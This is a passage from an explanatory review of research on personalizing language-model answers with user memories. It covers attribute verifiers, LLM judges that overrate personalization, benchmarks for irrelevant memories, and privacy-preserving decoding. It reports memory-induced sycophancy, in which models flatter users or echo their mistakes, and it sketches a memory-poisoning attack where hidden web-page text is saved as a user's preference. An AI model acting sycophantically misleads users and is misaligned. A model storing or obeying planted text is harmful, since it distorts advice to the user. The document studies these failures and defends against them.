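To catch these mistakes, Zhang, Liu and August trained a small language model, RoBERTa, as a verifier on the annotators' labels. It checks whether the relevant part of the chat supports each attribute. Unsupported attributes go back to the model that extracted them, which revises or removes them. For example, "is learning French" might become "has asked for a French translation". In a small test on 250 attributes, this raised the share that people accepted from 58 percent to above 90 percent.

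The verifier caught 92.6 percent of the bad attributes in its test data, but about 41 percent of those it flagged were fine. Its training penalized misses more than false alarms because a good attribute can survive revision, while a missed error goes straight into the profile. GPT-5.4 caught only 47.9 percent when it followed the annotators' instructions. A better prompt raised this to 97.3 percent but produced more false alarms than the small verifier.

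A higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean a more useful profile, since vague attributes are easier to accept. The verifier also depends on human annotation, but the labels can come from other people's chats, so Ana wouldn't have to provide any.

### Which facts should affect the answer?

For the second stage, the researchers paired attributes with 41 general prompts. People and five language models then marked whether each attribute should affect the answer in any way. Each person marked about 20 percent as relevant, while the models marked 40 to 60 percent. For example, an untrained Qwen3-4B marked being "a creative individual" as relevant to a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music.

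The models agreed with one another more than people did. The average Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.597 between two models, 0.426 between two people and 0.300 between a model and a person. Agreement among several LLM judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

Searching for attributes similar to the prompt worked even worse than asking a model. BM25 had an F1 of 0.243 and semantic search had 0.384, while the best untrained model reached 0.515. Training Qwen3-4B on people's decisions raised its F1 from 0.417 to 0.641. After training, it correctly classified the reader's creativity as irrelevant to a basic definition.

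The users hadn't asked these 41 questions, and real requests may have more to do with a person's life, so more attributes might matter in practice. The gap between people and models is still informative because both judged the same pairs.

### Are the personalized answers better?

In the third stage, each model wrote a generic answer and one that used the attributes people had marked as relevant. The annotators rated each pair from 1 (strongly prefer the generic answer) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalized one). In 54.6 percent of cases the rating was 3 or lower, meaning they did not prefer the personalized answer. The average rating was 3.18, so they had little preference overall.

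| Judge | Average rating | Rank correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

Every LLM judge overrated personalization. Llama overrated it the most, yet its ratings correlated most strongly with people's, so a judge can be moderately good at ranking answers and still exaggerate how much personalization helps. The annotators' ratings correlated at only 0.325 with one another, so part of the mismatch is disagreement about taste.

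Several open-weight models, acting as judges, also gave higher ratings to answers that openly mentioned the user's attributes, as in "Given your interest in machine learning...". People were nearly indifferent to these mentions, and Claude rated such answers 0.39 points lower. Models that mentioned attributes more often in their own answers tended to reward mentions more when judging. This comparison covers only five models, but it suggests that a model is a poor judge of personalization it wrote itself.

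Training a judge on the human ratings didn't solve the problem. The trained judges reached a correlation of only about 0.3.

### When readers judge answers written for them

*RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) had a more positive result with 50 people who had no medical training. Each person read expert-written summaries of three medical studies. For three other studies, they first asked a chatbot questions, and GPT-5.2 then wrote a summary based on that conversation.

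People understood the personalized summaries better, with an average comprehension score of 9.83 compared with 9.03. Of the 50 readers, 27 scored higher with the personalized summaries and 13 scored lower. Readers also rated the personalized summaries higher on all nine measures of quality. Their average rating for how well the summary suited them rose from 3.73 to 4.09 out of 5.

These readers judged text written for them, which the annotators in the other study couldn't do. But personalization may not explain the whole gain, because readers had already discussed the summarized study with a chatbot and always saw the personalized summaries last. These summaries also drew on questions the reader had just asked about the same study, which are much more relevant than most old records.

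Readers' ratings had almost no correlation with how much they understood. A satisfied user is therefore weak evidence that a personalized explanation worked.

### Simulated users are easier to learn from

Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran a simplified version of the experiment behind CIPHER twice, once with GPT-4o as the user and once with people. The user received summaries of Wikipedia articles and edited them for an assigned audience, such as children or busy managers. GPT-4o wrote the summaries in one of three ways:

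- with no information about earlier edits
- with up to five earlier summaries and the user's edited versions in the prompt
- with a written list of preferences, which it updated after each edit

With simulated users, both personalized methods beat the first method after a single edit and then stopped improving. With people, including earlier edits in the prompt brought no significant improvement across ten summaries. The written list did bring a significant improvement, but all eight people in that group had mostly cut sentences, and Gröner and Chiou suspected fatigue. They concluded that personalization was not worth the extra computing for real users, the opposite of what the simulation suggested.

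GPT-4o's edits were more consistent and more extreme than people's, which made its preferences easier to infer. Its texts for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's. The written preferences also left out important details. In one case, the description was that the user had "shortened the summary significantly", with no lengths given, and later summaries didn't get shorter.

Gröner and Chiou recruited 76 people for this experiment but analyzed only 30, after excluding those who dropped out, finished in under five minutes or left the first summary unchanged. The participants also wrote for an assigned audience, so the experiment doesn't measure their own tastes. Still, it shows that a simulation and a human test of the same methods can lead to opposite conclusions.

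### Which earlier results are in doubt?

| Kind of result | Examples | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| An LLM judge scores answers for simulated users | ALOE, UPSHIFT, the personal version of SDPO | The simulated user and the judge may share the same habits, and the judge may overrate personalization |
| A simulated user edits drafts | CIPHER | Real people edit less, and less consistently |
| A model infers preferences from invented chats | VIBE-BENCH, PersonaMem-v2 | Real chats are harder to interpret |
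| Predictions match real records | LaMP, MemoryCD, APeB | The records are real, but a match doesn't show that the user likes the answer |

Gains over a generic answer are the most doubtful, because LLM judges favored personalization too much in that comparison. A ranking of two personalized methods is more reliable, unless one of them mentions the user's traits more openly. CHAMELEON's results belong in the last row. They don't depend on an LLM judge, but nobody has asked users whether they prefer its answers.

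### Irrelevant memories in the prompt

A system can also have accurate information about Ana and use it where it isn't relevant. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) tests for this with 1,700 questions built around 20 people's long conversations. For example, if a user who often talks about cooking asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, the answer shouldn't mention food.

The benchmark also checks whether the system resists false claims and whether it gives varied answers to related questions. Variety is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the answers. If three answers have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.2, or 20 on the benchmark's scale of 0 to 100.

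The table shows results for GPT-4o mini with different memory systems. Higher is better in every column, and the overall score also covers tests not shown here. The last column measures how well each system answers questions about past conversations.

| Memory system | Unrelated questions | Varied answers | Resisting false facts | Overall | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 71.9 | 81.0 | 83.1 | |
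| Simple retrieval | 77.6 | 63.3 | 38.6 | 56.0 | 48.7 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 56.0 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 6.1 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 54.0 | 37.8 | 40.5 | 56.8 |
| MemOS | 42.7 | 54.7 | 39.2 | 41.9 | 77.9 |

Adding memory lowered the overall score of every model tested, by 26.2 to 61.1 percent. A system without memory can't bring up irrelevant memories, so its near-perfect score in the first column is unsurprising. The fall in resistance to false facts is more worrying, because answering those questions correctly doesn't require memory.

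Hu and colleagues found two likely causes. The memory systems returned records even when none were relevant, and the models gave each token of memory more than twice as much attention as each token of the question. Better search can't fully solve this, because a memory can be closely related to a question and still not belong in the answer. If Ana asks how noise-canceling headphones work, her preference for quiet kettles is related but doesn't change the explanation.

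The researchers tried five remedies that check or condense memories before the model answers. Some raised the benchmark score by up to 20 percent but lowered recall by up to 8.5 percent, while those that preserved recall improved the score by at most 6.7 percent. Zhang, Liu and August trained a selector on people's judgments of relevance, which may work better, but they didn't test it on OP-Bench. ENOUGH's controller has a related advantage because it can leave out all records.

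### Memory can make a model too agreeable

Models sometimes agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 38 people who used a chatbot for two weeks. Five models then gave personal advice with and without each person's history, and an LLM judge checked whether the answers pointed out anything the user had done wrong.

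A written memory profile increased excessive agreement by 45 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent in GPT-4.1 mini. It made no significant difference in GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, although the raw conversations increased excessive agreement in Llama by 25 percent. Synthetic conversations unrelated to the user increased it in Llama by 15 percent, so part of the effect may come from having a long conversation in the prompt.

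Models can also adopt a user's point of view without praising the user. The participants rated how closely two models' political explanations reflected the participants' own views. The explanations moved closer to a participant's views only when the model could infer those views from the conversations.

### How a memory system can lose a correction

Suppose Ana tells a chatbot that antibiotics cure colds, and the chatbot explains that they don't. A memory system might save only "believes antibiotics cure colds". When she later asks how to treat a cold, the model receives her mistake without the correction.

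Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, measured this with synthetic conversations in which a user expresses a misconception. Their main measure counts only questions that the model answers correctly without any history:

$$\text{sycophancy} = P(\text{answer matches the user's mistake} \mid \text{answer was correct without history})$$

GPT-5.2's rate on moral questions was 5.7 percent with the full conversation in the prompt. It rose to 18.1 percent with the memory system Zep, 34.3 percent with MemOS and 41.2 percent with Mem0. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where the rate was 1.1 percent with the full conversation and 2.6 to 3.7 percent with the memory systems. Most people agreed on the answers to the moral questions, but it is still more reasonable for a user's own values to influence those answers than answers about medicine.

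The researchers traced most of the problem to the step that extracts memories. Mem0's rate on moral questions was about the same whether the assistant had supported the mistake (43.7 percent) or challenged it (42.1 percent), which suggests that the assistant's replies hardly affected what Mem0 stored. When the user accepted the correction, the rate fell to 6.9 percent.

They then tested three remedies on Mem0. Recall in the table is accuracy on multiple-choice questions about long conversations, so it isn't comparable with recall in the OP-Bench table.

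| Version | Sycophancy, moral questions | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Mem0 | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| With a warning that memories may contain misconceptions | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| With the assistant's messages also used for extraction | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| With a summary of both sides in place of extracted facts | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The summary worked best because it kept the correction next to the mistake. But this version can't reconcile new summaries with old ones, so contradictions would build up over time. To make Mem0 read the assistant's messages, the researchers relabeled them as user messages, but Mem0 then often recorded the assistant's correction as another of the user's beliefs.

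### Accurate memories can mislead too

Accurate memories can also cause wrong answers, so removing false ones isn't enough. In *MemAdapter*, Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions where every retrieved memory was accurate and relevant. Adding the memories lowered accuracy from 96.0 to 77.3 percent, and every answer that changed from right to wrong followed the memory.

In one of their examples, the system knows that the user is a cardiologist. That is a good reason to use technical language when explaining a new guideline, but not to recommend the cardiologist's preferred treatment when the patient's test results favor another.

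MemAdapter handles this in three steps:

1. The model imagines different tasks in which the memory might come up and works out what it could justify in each.
2. It uses this to decide what the memory may influence in the current task.
3. It writes the answer and checks that each main claim has suitable support.

On a sycophancy benchmark with GPT-5.6-sol, MemAdapter raised average accuracy from 64.5 to 87.1 percent when paired with Mem0. When paired with simple retrieval, it raised average accuracy only from 85.4 to 88.6 percent, and accuracy on questions that called for personalization fell from 75.7 to 70.7 percent. MemAdapter's extra steps also take more computation. In a test with another model, three rounds of ordinary reflection achieved about 70 percent of MemAdapter's gain.

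### Personalization can distort facts

A history can change a factual answer even when the user never expressed an opinion about it. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, count an error as caused by personalization if the model answers correctly without the history and incorrectly with it. They describe the history's effect as a shift in the hidden state:

$$v_u = h(\text{question and history}) - h(\text{question})$$

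Suppose the first number in a hidden state represents a fact and the state is (3, 1). A shift of (0, 2) leaves the fact unchanged, but a shift of (−2, 2) reduces its value from 3 to 1. Sun and colleagues found that the history changed the hidden states more when the answer became wrong than when it stayed right. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove that the overlap caused the errors.

Their remedy, FPPS, uses a small trained probe to estimate the risk *p̂* that the history is distorting a factual answer. It then edits the hidden state at one layer:

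$$h_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} h - v_u & \text{if } \hat{p} \ge \tau \\ h + \gamma(\hat{p} - 0.5)\,s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The direction *s* points from the average state for questions that need the history toward the average state for factual questions. The threshold τ determines when to remove the history's effect completely, and γ sets the strength of the milder edit. The milder edit strengthens personalization when the risk is below 0.5.

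With Llama-3.1-8B and retrieved history, FPPS raised accuracy on factual questions from 8.8 to 80.4 percent, while accuracy on personal questions fell only from 35.6 to 34.8 percent. The 8.8 percent starting score probably reflects an unusually difficult test rather than typical accuracy in everyday use. Most of the benefit seems to come from removing the history's effect, because the version that used only the milder edit reached just 31.2 percent on factual questions. A system without access to hidden states could try something similar by leaving out the history when it judges that a question doesn't need it.

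In a separate teaching simulation, small student models queried larger teacher models about facts the students lacked. The students' final accuracy was 10.5 percent lower on average when the teacher's prompt included a personal history. The students were language models, so this doesn't show how much people would learn.

In Chan and colleagues' tests on health summaries, using profiles of real readers also made explanations less reliable. GPT-5.2's factuality score, which measures how well medical sources support the explanations added to a summary, fell from 0.642 without a profile to 0.509 with one. The check used only five short passages, so an unsupported claim wasn't necessarily false.

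### Harmful and planted records

Zhang and colleagues warned that hateful material in a user's history can carry over into CHAMELEON's answers. Even an ordinary profile can cause harm. Chan and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write health summaries for readers whose profiles were given either as first-person life stories or as plain lists. An LLM judge found biased framing in 6.5 percent of the summaries based on life stories and in none of those based on lists.

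Someone other than the user can also plant a record. Suppose Ana asks a chatbot to summarize a web page that contains the hidden sentence "This reader trusts only Brand X". If the memory system stores that sentence as her preference, it could affect the shopping advice she gets for months. This is plausible because the extraction model in *Re-Centering Humans* sometimes mistook the content of a task for a fact about the user, even when nobody had planted anything.

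How much a planted record could affect the answers Ana gets depends on the method. If the method uses a retriever, an attacker could fill a record with words that Ana's future questions are likely to contain, so that the retriever selects it. A steering vector averaged over 100 records would dilute a single planted one. CHAMELEON could be more vulnerable because it selects the most extreme records, and a planted one may be unlike anything Ana wrote.

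None of these experiments tested deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often one would succeed. A sensible precaution is to record the source of each memory and keep pasted text, web pages and fiction out of the profile. The system could also ask Ana before saving anything that would change its advice on health or money.

### Who can read the profile?

A readable profile is a privacy risk because anyone who gains access to it can read details such as "has asthma" or "is looking for a new job". Steering vectors and adapters aren't necessarily private either, even though they look like meaningless numbers.

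*Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (Salemi and Zamani, 2026) describes two problems with sending an encoded profile to a company's server. An attacker may be able to reconstruct much of the original text. If the encoded profile is good enough to personalize answers, the company can also use it to answer its own questions about the user. The second problem should apply to steering vectors and adapters too. Someone with Ana's adapter and the base model could generate text in her style and look for clues about her. An average vector probably reveals less detail than an adapter trained on every word she wrote, but the experiments described here don't compare them.

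Their method, P³, keeps the profile on the user's device. A large model on the server sees only the question and drafts a few tokens at a time. A small model on the device checks the draft using the profile. It compares the probability of each drafted token with that of its own favorite:

$$\frac{p_{\text{device}}(\text{drafted token})}{\max_t\, p_{\text{device}}(t)}$$

If the ratio is below a threshold, the device replaces the token and the server continues from there. Suppose the server drafts "powerful" in advice about vacuum cleaners. The device gives that word a probability of 0.05 and "quiet" 0.5, so the ratio is 0.1. With a threshold of 0.2, the device replaces "powerful" with "quiet".

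P³ achieved 90.3 to 95.7 percent of the quality of a system that sent the profile to the server. In simulated attacks, it leaked only 1.5 to 3.5 percent more than sending the question alone. Some leakage is unavoidable because the server sees the corrected words. The device can replace names and other identifying details with placeholders, but a word like "quiet" still reveals something about Ana.

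Ana can find the mistakes in a readable profile, which she can't do with vectors or adapters. She would notice at once that it wrongly lists French as a language she is learning, or that the marketing experience in it belonged to a character in a story. Correcting these mistakes could also make later answers more accurate, just as accepting a correction in conversation reduced sycophancy with Mem0.

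Inspection can't fix every problem, because Ana may approve a true fact that the model later uses badly, as in the cardiologist example. Listing the stored facts behind each answer would also help, because she could then tell the system to ignore one for a particular question without deleting it from her profile.
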